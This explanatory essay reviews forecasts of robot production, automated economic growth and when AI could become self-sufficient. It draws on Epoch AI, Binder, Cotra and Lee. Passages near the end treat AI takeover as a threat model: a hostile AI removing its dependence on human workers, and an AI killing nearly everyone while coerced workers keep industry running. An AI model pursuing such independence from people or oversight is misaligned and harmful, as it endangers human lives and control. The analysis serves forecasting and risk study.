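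Epoch AI uses past emergencies to estimate how sudden demand might change these trends. US production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. American and European production of artillery shells was flat until the war in Ukraine, then grew 1.7-fold a year. In the most comparable cases, the yearly growth factor became 1.4 to 2.2 times as large. A similar shock would cut the doubling time to 10 to 16 months for robot arms, wheeled robots and drones, and to five to eight months for four-legged robots.

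The first delay is building new factories. In China, a rushed build takes six to nine months, and Tesla's Shanghai factory went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. In most Western countries, a new factory takes two years or more, although converting an existing car plant takes six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, roughly 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those plants would take about 40,000 workers, and running them would take between 40,000 and 120,000.

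In *AI 2027*, car plants are converted to make robots, and robot production reaches a million a month. Epoch AI estimates that a factory can make about 0.09 humanoids per square foot a year, close to the 0.1 cars per square foot of a car plant. A converted plant might therefore make about as many robots as it did cars, so the lighter weight of humanoids probably doesn't explain the story's production rate.

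Parts are the other constraint. Precision reducers are scarce, though cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful. The humanoid in the study needs six planetary reducers, for joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, often in the elbows. The world makes about three million planetary and two million cycloidal reducers a year. Either supply would limit production to 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming nobody else buys any reducers. Robots with very dexterous hands might need three times as many reducers or more, which would lower the limit to around 170,000 unless designers found another way to move the fingers.

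Manufacturers can raise this limit fairly quickly. Reducers must be accurate to a few thousandths of a millimetre, but they are much easier to make than chips because their production doesn't require clean rooms. Epoch AI expects output to at least quadruple by 2030 under current plans, and thinks a demand shock could raise it 10- to 30-fold. Torque sensors and high-resolution encoders, which measure force and position, would run short next, at about 1.25 million humanoids a year. Data on their production is incomplete, so the true limit may be higher.

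Epoch AI then gives an example in which the shock comes at the end of 2027, when factories make about 200,000 humanoids a year. By the end of 2030, making 1.5 to 3 million a year seems clearly achievable and 5 to 10 million plausible, while more than 15 million would require things to go unusually well. In *AI 2027*, with superintelligences in charge, production reaches 12 million a year by the end of 2028.

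### Why the two estimates can both be right

Epoch AI's three-year doubling time is for robots today, when people make them. It is consistent with Davidson and Hadshar's one-year doubling time, which is for a fully automated economy where robots make robots. The reducer limit applies to the earlier period, since robots that could do any factory job could also build and staff reducer factories.

Growth might even be faster in the earlier period. To go from 200,000 humanoids a year to between 5 and 10 million in three years, production would have to double every six to eight months. As in *AI 2027*, a small robot industry can draw on a much larger economy. The doubling time could lengthen to a year or more once robots had to expand their own mines, power stations and fabs, and would shorten again only as the learning curves took effect.

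Combining the two studies gives a rough estimate of the deployment gap. In the example, factories would have made about 4 to 8 million humanoids by the end of 2030, three years after robots became capable. Cotra guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of workers. If the number is 30 million, and each robot does the work of six people as Davidson and Hadshar assume, 5 million robots would be enough. If each robot replaces only one person, a stock of 6 million would have to keep doubling for more than two more years. The wait would be three to six years, compared with Cotra's guess of at most a couple. It would be longer if households, shops and armies bought most of the robots.

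Some jobs, however, don't need a new humanoid. A reader of Davidson and Hadshar pointed out that Tesla already has enough cars for a large driverless fleet and lacks only the AI to drive them. Mines likewise already have many of the trucks, drills and excavators they need. If better AI could operate these machines directly, robots would be needed only for repairs and odd jobs, and mines could replace most of their workers before the reducer shortage ended.

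## An input-output model of a fully automated economy

Davidson and Hadshar's factory accounts leave out the mines and power stations that factories depend on. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, includes them in a model of the whole US economy, which he summarised in AI Frontiers in August 2026. He assumes that machines can do every job but that no other technology improves, and calculates that production could then double about once a year, which is similar to Forethought's result. He also works out when each industry would grow, with machinery and metals first and electricity last.

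### What the tables record

An input-output table lists what every industry buys from every other. One entry might give the value of the electricity that aluminium smelters bought in a year. Dividing it by the value of the aluminium they made gives the electricity needed for each dollar of aluminium. Repeating this for everything that smelters buy gives a recipe for aluminium. Wassily Leontief, the economist who developed the method in the 1930s, used it in 1945 to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and came within a couple of percentage points.

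The US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the results into tables. The latest tables cover 402 industries in 2017. Binder uses 398 industries in the technical version of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, his 2026 series of posts.

A recipe covers only what a plant uses up, such as ore and electricity, but a smelter also needs furnaces and buildings that last for years. Binder gets the value of each industry's equipment and buildings, and how fast they wear out, from companion tables. He adds about $7 trillion of roads, water systems and public power plants, which companies use but don't own.

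Binder then replaces the workers. Every industry buys AI services from data centres, and industries with manual work also buy robots. He assumes that a robot costs $30,000 and does the work of about four people because it works almost without a break.

### The fastest rate at which everything can grow

If people consumed nothing, an economy could use its output in three ways: as materials for more production, as replacements for worn-out equipment, and as additional equipment. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out the fastest growth that such an economy could sustain. In a simplified form of Binder's version, output has to satisfy

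x = Ax + δBx + gBx.

Here *x* is yearly output. *A* is the value of the materials used up to make one dollar of output, and *B* is the value of the equipment and buildings needed to make one dollar of output a year. *δ* is the share of the equipment and buildings that wears out each year, and *g* is the growth rate.

Suppose a single industry makes everything, with invented figures of A = 0.4, B = 0.8 and δ = 0.06. Of each dollar of output, 40 cents goes on materials. Replacing worn-out equipment takes 0.06 × 0.8, or about 5 cents, which leaves 55 cents for new equipment. The growth rate is therefore

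g = (1 − 0.4 − 0.048) ÷ 0.8 = 0.69 a year.

Because growth compounds continuously, the doubling time is the natural logarithm of 2 (0.693) divided by *g*, which is one year in this example.

With hundreds of industries, *x* becomes a list of outputs, while *A* and *B* become grids with a row and a column for each industry. Binder also uses different rates of wear for different kinds of equipment. He then has to find a mix of industries that can all grow at the same rate. Too few smelters would leave machine factories short of metal, while extra smelters would sit idle. A theorem about such grids guarantees that a balanced mix exists, and its growth rate is the fastest the economy can sustain.

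### A doubling about once a year

The result depends on how many hours a week plants run. The table gives Binder's figures for plants that work around the clock, with normal stops for maintenance. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption added | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Industries pay for robots and computing | 0.79 | 11 months |
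| Mines and fuel supplies need twice as much equipment | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment takes a month to enter use, and buildings six months | 0.59 | 14 months |
| People consume nearly half of what could go into growth | 0.32 | 26 months |

In AI Frontiers, Binder gives rounder doubling times of about a year, well under two years with construction delays, and 20 months if the economy reinvests half its output. Halving the growth rate in the table's second row gives a doubling time of 21 months, so the 20-month figure probably leaves out both the delays and the extra cost of mining and fuel. A little over two years is a better estimate for an economy that also has to support people.

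Binder also writes there that robots and chips could cost ten times as much without slowing growth significantly, but his technical figures don't support this. With both costs multiplied by ten, the growth rate in the second row falls from 0.79 to 0.46, and the doubling time rises from 11 months to 18. Growth would still be extremely fast by today's standards.

The result doesn't depend much on American data. Binder repeats the calculation for 18 countries, assuming that labour is free and plants run their present hours. The average doubling time is 1.3 years, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable. France's doubling time is about a year, and Germany's is the longest at 1.8 years.

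Binder thinks the true rate would be higher, because today's recipes suit an economy where labour is expensive. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* removes offices and other things that only human workers need, brings average plants closer to the best ones, and replaces some durable machines with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. It also lets some industries use older methods. A 1947 steel mill needed more workers but less equipment than a modern one, which would be an advantage once robots were cheap. With such changes, Binder's central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months. The gain from less durable machines is uncertain, because it relies on an AI's guesses about how far each kind of equipment could change.

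Vasco Grilo, who shared Forethought's interview with Binder in September 2026, thinks the analysis shows that an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little evidence of how likely it is. Full automation of work is an assumption of the model, and Binder argues for it separately. He writes that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation won't happen.

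### Machinery first, electricity last

In an economy growing at its fastest steady rate, mines, fabs and power stations all double in the same year, because each needs the others' output to grow. No sector is automated before another either, because Binder assumes that machines do all the work from the start.

The model produces an order only when it starts from the industries that exist now. The table compares the US economy's mix of industries in 2017 with the mix that grows fastest.

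| Industry | Share of output in 2017 | Share in the fastest-growing mix |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Robots | near zero | 1.4% |
| Data centres | counted elsewhere | 0.5% |

An invented economy with two industries shows how such a mismatch produces an order. Making one machine a year takes half a machine's worth of equipment and 0.2 units of electricity, and making one unit of electricity a year takes two machines. The machines don't wear out. In steady growth, this economy makes five machines for each unit of electricity, and both outputs double every seven and a half months.

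Now suppose the economy starts out producing only one machine a year for each unit of electricity. It has spare power, so all the new machines go into making more machines. Machine output doubles every four months until it has grown fivefold, which takes nearly ten months. The power stations then need to expand, and electricity output reaches double its initial level about 17 months after the start. Machinery grows first because the economy begins with too little of it, even though both industries are equally hard to automate.

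In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same for the US economy, simplified to 71 sectors. An imaginary planner chooses which sectors to expand, while people keep consuming as much as they do now. Machinery and primary metals double within months, and construction takes somewhat longer. Utilities, which supply mainly electricity, are the slowest to double, partly because power stations need a lot of equipment for each dollar of output. Utilities are also a large industry already, with less spare output to redirect.

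| Utility output reaches | Plants run their present hours | Plants run around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Twice today's level | 4.3 years | 2.4 years |
| Four times | 6.2 years | 3.8 years |
| Eight times | 7.7 years | 4.9 years |

These figures assume that new plants work as soon as the economy has made their parts. Including realistic construction delays lengthens the first doubling time in the last column from 2.4 years to about four. That matches the summary in AI Frontiers, where electricity doubles in about four years and again in another two.

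Robots are less of a constraint. Their number starts near zero, passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. If each robot does the work of four people, 20 million robots could do the work of 80 million people, about half the US workforce. Machine tools, which cut and shape metal parts, are scarcer at the start, because every new factory needs them and the United States makes few.

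The timetable differs from that of *AI 2027*, where the robot economy begins with converted car factories and gets its own mines and power last. Binder tests a similar shortcut by letting the planner dismantle existing buildings and equipment and reuse the parts elsewhere. This brings the doubling of electricity forward by a few months at most, because most of the surplus is housing and much of the rest is still in use. Converting car factories might produce the first robots much sooner but do little to speed up growth in the power supply.

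The economy in Binder's model also needs much more metal early on. Doubling smelter output within months takes a lot of extra ore or scrap, so some of the growth in mining and refining would have to come early, even if people still worked in the mines.

That last possibility matters because industry could expand before or after its infrastructure becomes autonomous. Binder expects the boom to raise the prices of physical goods at first, so that idle factories reopen and more people may crowd into them. The fastest-growing industry could also hire the most workers. His timetable is therefore good evidence about where capacity would be short, but it doesn't show when the first mine or power station would run without people.

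A robot economy that started small would not take much longer to dominate. In a simpler calculation, Binder assumes that investors put a fixed share of GDP each year into a separate industry that reinvests everything it makes. Total output doubles in about five years if they invest 13 per cent, roughly the share the US now spends on buildings and equipment, and in about twelve years if they invest 0.1 per cent.

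### Oil runs short before metals

Mining makes up about 1 per cent of output in Binder's model, so he expects even large increases in its cost to have little effect. This is true of metals, where the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.77 if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mines needed ten times as much equipment.

Copper is probably the most important limit among the metals. Ore mined today contains about 0.5 per cent copper, compared with 2 per cent in 1900. Binder estimates that an economy ten times larger would have to use ore with 0.15 per cent copper, and that mines would need 3.3 times as much equipment per ton of copper. Manufacturers could use aluminium for most wiring, although the wires would be thicker.

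If oil and gas extraction needed ten times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall by almost half, to 0.41. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain. Binder estimates that doubling the world's stock of buildings and equipment would use 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and that a fivefold increase would use more than remains. If the whole world grew on his US timetable, cheap oil would run out about four to six years after full automation. Natural gas would last much longer, and coal longer still, but burning that much of either would badly damage the climate.

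An economy that stopped burning fossil fuels could still grow quickly. In Binder's model, the economy's doubling time rises from 11 months to about 17 if power comes from nuclear plants at the costs expected for 2030, and to about 18 if it comes from solar panels with four hours of battery storage. One reader objected that four hours is not nearly enough for a reliable supply, and Binder agreed. More storage would make solar power slower to expand, and electricity is already the slowest industry in the transition he models.

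### Advanced chips inside an average

The model could easily miss a bottleneck in advanced chip-making. Binder has separate equipment figures for only about 70 broad industries, so he gives each of his 398 industries the average for its broad industry. In the model, a leading-edge fab therefore needs no more equipment per dollar of output than other electronics plants. The transition model, with its 71 sectors, has no separate chip industry. Broad categories hide other bottlenecks too. Binder's recipe for a robot combines machinery, electronics, vehicles and electrical equipment, but does not separately list the precision gears that limit humanoid production in Epoch AI's study.

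A LessWrong commenter on *The AI Industrial Explosion* thought that advanced chips would probably be the main constraint on doubling physical capital every year. Binder, who posts as djbinder, replied that chips are a small part of the capital an economy needs, and that building more fabs can make up for long lead times. He also doubted there would be a bottleneck during the transition, but said that he hadn't investigated it in detail and that there might be a hidden one in a larger sector.

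Binder's recipes use inputs in fixed proportions, so even an input that makes up a small share of output can't be replaced. If chips were 1 per cent of output and could double only every five years, the other 99 per cent would have to slow to the same pace once the economy had used up its spare chips. Another reader pointed out that production of older kinds of chips may be much easier to expand, which would help wherever robots and machines could use them.

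*Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing*, a post by an engineer at a Samsung fab in the United States, starts from a forecast that leading-edge capacity will grow by 14 per cent a year. The engineer estimates that AI that does all digital office work at ten times human speed, together with capable humanoid robots, would raise this to only 17 or 18 per cent over two to three years. Capacity would then double in a little over four years instead of five.

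The engineer mostly cites physical delays. Assembling and installing one of ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines takes seven to nine months. A wafer can spend months in the fab, and a new process typically needs one or two years of trial production before enough of the chips work. Thousands of steps affect each other in ways nobody can fully simulate. The engineer calls the final percentages a guess, but bases the account of the steps on more than three years of building AI for fabs.

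Long delays alone wouldn't slow growth that much. In one of Binder's calculations, the economy doubles in 18 months even with an average delay of two years before buildings are useful and six months before equipment is. A two-year average delay corresponds to about four years of construction, because materials arrive throughout the work. For chip production to grow as slowly as the engineer expects, something must also limit how many machines ASML and its suppliers can build at once.

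Such a limit is plausible for the first few years, the only years the engineer covers. Binder's more detailed treatment of delays leaves out order backlogs, because a queue for turbines or transformers doesn't change how long one takes to make. This is reasonable for steady growth, but at the start the queue exists because demand has outrun capacity, and customers have to wait for their orders.

How much a chip shortage would matter depends on how much computing power it takes to replace a worker. Binder assumes that a server with eight H100s can replace about 130 people, or 16 per chip. The 100 million H100 equivalents that Dean projects for the end of 2027 could then do the work of 1.6 billion people. But Binder's assumption relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that has a plausible range of four orders of magnitude. If replacing a worker took a hundred times as much computing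 power, the same chips could replace only 16 million people. Fabs would then have to expand almost at once, whereas under Binder's assumption the expansion could be delayed for years.

### A growth model with separate chips

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of economic growth that separates computing hardware from other equipment. A planner divides the economy's output among consumption, chips, research on hardware and software, and everything else. When growth is already very fast, doubling the pace of investment in computing power more than quadruples the cost. Epoch AI justifies this partly by the 1.6 to 2.2 years it takes to build a fab and start production. The stock of chips also shrinks by about 30 per cent a year as chips fail or become obsolete.

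Heat ultimately limits usable computing power, which in *GATE* levels off when the most efficient possible chips use energy equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. This limit is equivalent to nearly seven quadrillion H100s, about 26 doublings beyond Dean's projection for 2027. Fab construction would slow growth long before heat did.

The model doesn't imply an order for the four systems. It places all work on a scale from 0 to 1, and AI moves up the scale as developers train it with more computing power. But points on the scale aren't matched to specific tasks, so fab repair might be automated before or after mining-truck driving. Epoch AI acknowledges that the model doesn't distinguish manual from cognitive tasks, and that data for physical work could be especially costly to gather. The model also splits investment into only two groups, one with fabs and data centres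 and the other with power stations and mines, so at most it could show which group receives money first.

### If one task in 20 still needs people

Binder accepts in AI Frontiers that some tasks might resist automation. If people still had to do one task in 20, he argues, workers from the other 19 could move to it. The task would then have 20 times as many workers, so production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. He expects AI to have learned the task by then. Twentyfold growth is a little over four doublings, which would take about six to nine years on his transition timetable, not counting construction delays.

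The number 20 holds only if the remaining task takes a twentieth of all labour. If it already occupied half the workforce, moving everyone else to it would only double production. People must also be able to do the work, and a displaced lorry driver can't repair a lithography machine without training.

*GATE* includes two extreme cases, one where workers can move freely between tasks and one where nobody can change tasks. It also has a setting for how far extra work of one kind can make up for a shortage of another. If machines do unlimited amounts of work on 95% of tasks, its formula limits the economy's total labour input to the following levels.

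| | Every task needed in fixed proportion | Tasks partly make up for each other |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change tasks | No growth | 20 times |
| Everyone can change tasks | 20 times | 400 times |

Every ceiling in the table is finite. The right-hand column uses an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, where 1 would mean that enough of one task could always make up for a shortage of another. The economists Jones and Tonetti make the same assumption in a model of "weak links", in which total production stays limited even if the output of some tasks is infinite.

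Binder's figure matches the lower left cell. Fixed proportions are realistic for physical infrastructure, because extra mining can't make up for a broken machine in a fab. The assumption that workers can move freely between jobs is less realistic. If only one displaced worker in five could learn the remaining task, the ceiling would be 4.8 times present production instead of 20, though it would rise as people trained. The Samsung engineer says entry-level fab technicians take eight to ten weeks to train and two years to qualify fully, both short compared with the time that twentyfold growth would take. The argument is weakest for specialists whose skills take decades to acquire.

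It also concerns growth rather than independence from people. An economy could become 20 times larger while people still did one task in 20, such as the repairs and odd jobs that Lee expects companies to leave to them. If an AI killed those people, their tasks would go undone, and every industry that relied on them would eventually stop.

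## Cotra's and Lee's forecasts of self-sufficient AI

Binder assumes from the start that machines can do every job. Cotra and Lee disagree about when machines will be able to do the jobs AI depends on. Cotra thinks this will probably happen by early 2036, while Lee's median forecast is about 2076.

Cotra proposed self-sufficient AI as a forecasting target in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), when people were arguing about whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) had already arrived. She thought the usual definitions of AGI were too vague to settle the argument. Wikipedia's, for instance, covers "virtually all cognitive tasks", which readers interpret very differently. She instead asks whether the AIs could keep copying themselves, using only the machines already in place, if every human suddenly died.

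Whether AI is self-sufficient depends on how many robots people have already installed as well as on what AI can do, and Cotra regards this as an advantage. She expects AI companies, fabs and the makers of fab equipment to race to automate, and considers doubt about this an important disagreement with her about the future. She distinguishes self-sufficiency from takeover because an AI might control the world while people still did essential physical work.

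### Requirements or steps in time?

Cotra lists the tasks, from maintaining power supplies and buildings to mining quartz and making chips, in roughly the order AIs left alone would face them. Over a longer period, the AIs would also have to replace exhausted energy supplies and materials, adapt to heat and pollution from their own industry, and guard against geomagnetic storms, which can damage electricity grids.

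This order doesn't imply that companies will automate power stations before mines while people are still alive. The date of self-sufficient AI depends on when AIs can do all of Cotra's tasks.

AI could become self-sufficient before mining ran without people, if the AIs could reopen idle mines before stocks of mined materials ran out. It probably couldn't do so until electric power and data-centre upkeep ran without people.

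### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Cotra set out three thresholds of automation in *Six milestones for AI automation*, an April 2026 post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. She defined them by what would happen to an industry's output if its people, or its machines, disappeared.

| Threshold | When an industry reaches it |
|---|---|
| Adequacy | Machines alone can produce something, however little |
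| Parity | Losing the AIs would reduce output more than losing the people |
| Supremacy | Losing the people would increase output |

Farming is Cotra's example of an industry that falls short of adequacy. If nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would stand still, and output would fall by 100 per cent. If farmers lost their machines instead, yields would probably fall by well over 90 per cent. The two losses add up to more than 100 per cent because farmers and machines depend on each other. In chess, computers have reached supremacy. Someone who wanted to win as many games as possible per dollar would use computers alone, since a human partner would add expense and could at best agree with every move.

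Adequacy is harder to judge in infrastructure than in farming. A solar farm can generate electricity for years with nobody on site, so it would look adequate after a month and inadequate after several decades. A fair test has to last longer than the system would take to run down.

The six milestones come from applying the thresholds to AI research and then to AI production. Cotra's "AI production" includes chips, fabs, the factories that equip them, power plants and everything else that goes into making and running AI. Data centres, power, chip-making and mining therefore fall into one category, and the milestones don't order them. Production can become adequate only when the slowest of the four does, because the others eventually stop without it.

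Adequate production might support only a small population of AIs. If chip output fell to 100,000 a year when people disappeared, and each chip lasted six years, the AIs could maintain at most 600,000 chips, 3 per cent of the 20 million that the largest designers had shipped by late 2025. Cotra places production supremacy well past the point where AI is barely self-sufficient. At production supremacy, she writes, people would be worse than useless at any physical goal whose success an outsider could judge, such as mining ore or launching something into space.

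In April 2026, Cotra expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years. She wouldn't have been shocked if it already had, although she thought progress would probably stop within weeks at a company that replaced all its researchers with AI agents. Parity might take another couple of years and would give AI companies the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands. She thought supremacy could follow within one more year, around 2031. Her ten-year forecast for self-sufficient AI runs to early 2036, which would leave roughly five years after supremacy for the physical work.

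### From automated research to automated mines

Cotra argues that AI production could follow AI research quickly. Automated researchers would probably create AIs that learn a new skill from far less data than today's systems need. These AIs could learn to control robots, mine ore, do electrical engineering and make chips. After that, the main job would be to install AI in enough places and build enough actuators for it to operate.

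Reed's *The Goodhart Singularity* (2026) replies that learning from less data is no help where the data don't exist. Language models are good at programming partly because the internet contains the code itself. For most other jobs it contains only descriptions and advice, and Reed compares learning from these to training a chess computer on commentary instead of games. He also doubts that AIs in a closed data centre could make up for the missing experience with simulated practice, because they couldn't tell whether it was improving their real performance. Even in programming, human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a common test.

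Reed's argument works best for goals such as winning an election, where success depends on what other people want. A fab gives clearer feedback, since engineers can measure whether a chip works, but an AI could get that feedback only from real machines. As the Samsung engineer noted, a wafer can spend months in the fab, so an AI that had to wait for finished chips would get only a few rounds of results a year, however many wafers it tried at once.

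The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a similar point about testing. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his conversation with Cotra, she summarises his view that developers must wait for a system to fail in real conditions before it can learn from the failures, and that people may not want to be test subjects in the meantime. If Reed and Narayanan are right, companies will have to install mediocre robots in mines and fabs to get the data needed to build good ones. Deployment would then begin before the capability gap had closed, and the systems with the most robots already at work would have an advantage.

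Cotra guesses that deployment will trail capability by at most a couple of years, which is also a short lag by historical standards. According to Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions* on Astral Codex Ten, personal computers took about 20 years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for those jobs. Alexander suggests ten years as a simple median for AI, which has so far spread faster than the PC in nearly every way. Adoption could be quicker still, because AI can organise it.

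That estimate covers the whole economy, whereas Cotra's covers the AI industry, which she describes as lightly regulated and keen on new technology. AI companies could also take over suppliers that were slow to automate. If full capability is still several years away, she expects earlier AI systems to have automated much of the industry by then, so the newest ones would fit in quickly.

These reasons fit AI companies and chip designers much better than mines and power companies, which face more regulation and have less of a software culture. Cotra's reasoning therefore implies, though she doesn't say so, that robots would spread through fabs faster than through mines and power stations. AI companies could change this by buying their own mines and power plants, but they would still need permits.

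### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. In her Planned Obsolescence predictions for that year, she gave it a 2.5 per cent chance by the end of December. In the main route she imagined, AIs about as good as the best human experts in every field would appear quickly. They would then find ways to run all the necessary industry with the 10,000 or so humanoid robots that factories were making, or with other existing machines. If today's AI depends on 30 million workers, each of those robots would have to replace 3,000 people. The 2.5 per cent therefore mostly reflects the chance that very capable AIs could invent a far simpler industry.

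In his debate with Cotra, Lee gave self-sufficient AI less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of never happening. His median was 50 years. Weighting the two forecasts equally gives about a 25 to 30 per cent chance by 2036, provided Cotra's figure is only a little above half.

Lee's pessimism comes from reporting on robots. Six years before the debate, he went to George Mason University to see Starship's delivery robots, wheeled boxes that bring people lunch at four miles an hour. They seemed to work well, and he wrote that they might soon be everywhere. Starship has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Lee can't say exactly why, but suspects some mixture of engineering for reliability, human maintenance and thin profits. He also points to Waymo, whose driverless taxis basically work but will take years to replace most taxis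 because the company needs factories and regulatory approval.

### Robot hands and worn-out motors

Today's humanoid robots aren't very useful. Cotra leans towards blaming the AI that controls them, as she does for the slow progress of self-driving cars. If she is right, better AI could make existing robots useful. Lee puts more weight on the robots' hardware. A human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, which is difficult for a robot.

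Clara Collier, the moderator, raised the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers lack the sensors to record what a hand feels, so robots have no such data to learn from. Others reply that robots could use different senses, just as self-driving cars use radar and lasers to make up for what cameras miss. Lee thought cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks, perhaps after engineers had redesigned machines with bigger knobs. This makes hands a less serious obstacle than he first suggested.

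Lee's objection about durability is harder to answer. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on its battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Cotra asked whether extrapolating would be right if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year. Lee accepted that manufacturing growth is predictable once it starts, but argued that a robot that went back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would never be worth buying.

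The table shows when the number of working robots would reach three levels if production doubled every year, starting from the 16,000 humanoids that Epoch AI counts for 2025.

| Working robots | If robots don't wear out | If each lasts a year | If each lasts a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 2035 | 2036 | 2042 |
| 100 million | 2037 | 2038 | 2044 |
| 1 billion | 2040 | 2041 | 2047 |

Durable robots would reach 30 million just within Cotra's ten years. They would reach Lee's range of 100 million to a billion 12 to 15 years after 2025. Lee expects reaching that range to take 10 to 20 years from the first prototype with all the abilities of a human body, so he and Cotra may not differ much about the speed of production, though they do differ about whether the robots of 2025 count as the start.

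In the table, a robot lifetime of one year adds a delay of only one year, and a lifetime of one week adds seven years. But production would probably not keep doubling if robots broke every week, because few customers would want them. Durability therefore matters most at the beginning, when robots have to earn enough to pay for the next factory.

### The last 1 per cent at a mine in Chile

Robots that do 99 per cent of a job may still need a person nearby. Lee's examples include mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace cables, and connecting fibres in crawl spaces. These jobs are spread around the world, so a few people in one place couldn't do them all. If the AIs need a material from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do whatever its machines can't.

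It is also hard to predict how long the remaining 1 per cent will take. Lee says that ten years ago Waymo's software handled 99 per cent of cases correctly, and people who tried to extrapolate when it would reach 99.99 per cent found this very hard. Going from 99 to 99.99 per cent means cutting the number of failures a hundredfold.

Cotra expects robots to develop from single-purpose factory machines into general-purpose systems that can handle mining, construction, maintenance and unfamiliar problems. She compares this with intellectual work, where programmers first automated narrow tasks such as arithmetic and chess one by one. Language models then learned coding, conversation, essay writing and history at around the same time, because developers trained them on a very broad range of text. Reed objects that most physical jobs have no source of training data comparable to the internet, which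 language models learned from.

Lee suggested that some human abilities might need a different kind of technology. Aeroplanes are in some ways more sophisticated than birds, but nobody can build a machine that lands on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. Likewise, steel and plastic fingers may never heal after a cut. A perfect replacement for the human body could therefore be very hard to build, but self-sufficient AI doesn't require one, since another robot could replace a robot's damaged finger.

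The argument about the last 1 per cent is stronger for companies than for a hostile AI. A company has little reason to automate a rare repair that one employee can do cheaply, and moving displaced workers into the remaining tasks, as Binder suggests, would let industry grow while it still depended on people. An AI that planned to do without people would have reason to remove that dependence even at a loss, but it would still have to make robots that could do the repairs.

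### What fab engineers have never written down

Lee thinks that if every employee of the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan know details such as which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault, and much of this *tacit knowledge* isn't in any textbook.

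Cotra replied, first, that AI companies could train their systems on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, using reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things and learns from the results. The companies would have a reason to do so, because automating the Taiwanese engineers' work would be profitable. Cotra's second reply was that AIs might become good enough at learning to work out missing details themselves. They would read the textbooks, do the job badly at first, and improve by trial and error.

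The first reply avoids much of the problem in Lee's thought experiment, because the AIs would have worked beside the engineers for years. But they would need access to the fabs. Reed expects companies that hold data about real work to have more bargaining power than they realise, and TSMC would be an obvious case. It could charge a high price for its engineers' experience, or refuse to share it. The second reply requires no cooperation from TSMC, but the AIs would have to learn enough before existing chips wore out. If everyone had died, they would also have to keep the power on and repair the robots while they learned.

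The knowledge also affects whether automating a fab would be profitable, which Lee had doubted. He agreed that more fabs would be profitable, but suspected that the main obstacle to building them in America was transferring Taiwanese expertise. He added that Taiwanese workers might be more willing to work night shifts.

If Lee is right about the obstacle, an AI that had learned this expertise would be extremely valuable, because a company could copy it to any number of new fabs. His explanation for slow growth is therefore also a reason for companies to try to automate the work. Cotra predicted that people would push for this, and Lee agreed. Their remaining disagreement is about whether the attempt would succeed within ten years.

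### AI with a human workforce

Cotra asked Lee about a weaker milestone, in which about a thousand unskilled people with cameras and earpieces keep a population of AIs going by following AI instructions. Lee thought an AI could run a whole society this way at least a decade before robots could do everything at a reasonable cost, although he hoped people wouldn't put up with it.

Lee thought self-sufficient AI would need tens of millions of people. Cotra explained that in her version, millions of robots would do most of the work and thousands of people would handle odd jobs. Lee still disagreed, though he wasn't sure whether the right number was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. Ten million would be 10,000 times Cotra's original figure of one thousand.

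Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours of work a week, or just over four people working 40 hours each. A thousand people could therefore staff about 240 posts. That would be far too few if every mine, power station and parts factory needed someone on site at all times. If machines failed only occasionally, travelling repair crews could cover many more sites, though stoppages would last longer. The AIs could also close industries that serve only human consumers, which Lee's estimate for a modern civilisation seems to include. But someone or something would still have to provide their human workers with food, housing and medicine.

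Cotra wants to track this number because it changes what an AI would need for a takeover. She guesses it is tens of millions today, which is too many people for an AI to control in secret. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, the AI might need only a small group of coerced workers or willing defectors. An AI could then kill nearly everyone and keep its industry running, perhaps years before it was self-sufficient.

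### How much the forecasts are worth

Personal forecasts are judgements, and they can change quickly. In *AI Timelines*, a dialogue from 2023, Kokotajlo, Cotra and the researcher Ege Erdil estimated when AI could do 99 per cent of fully remote jobs. Their medians were 4, 13 and 40 years away respectively, although each had spent hundreds of hours on the question. Cotra's median fell in 2036. She now expects self-sufficient AI, a much harder milestone, by about the same date.

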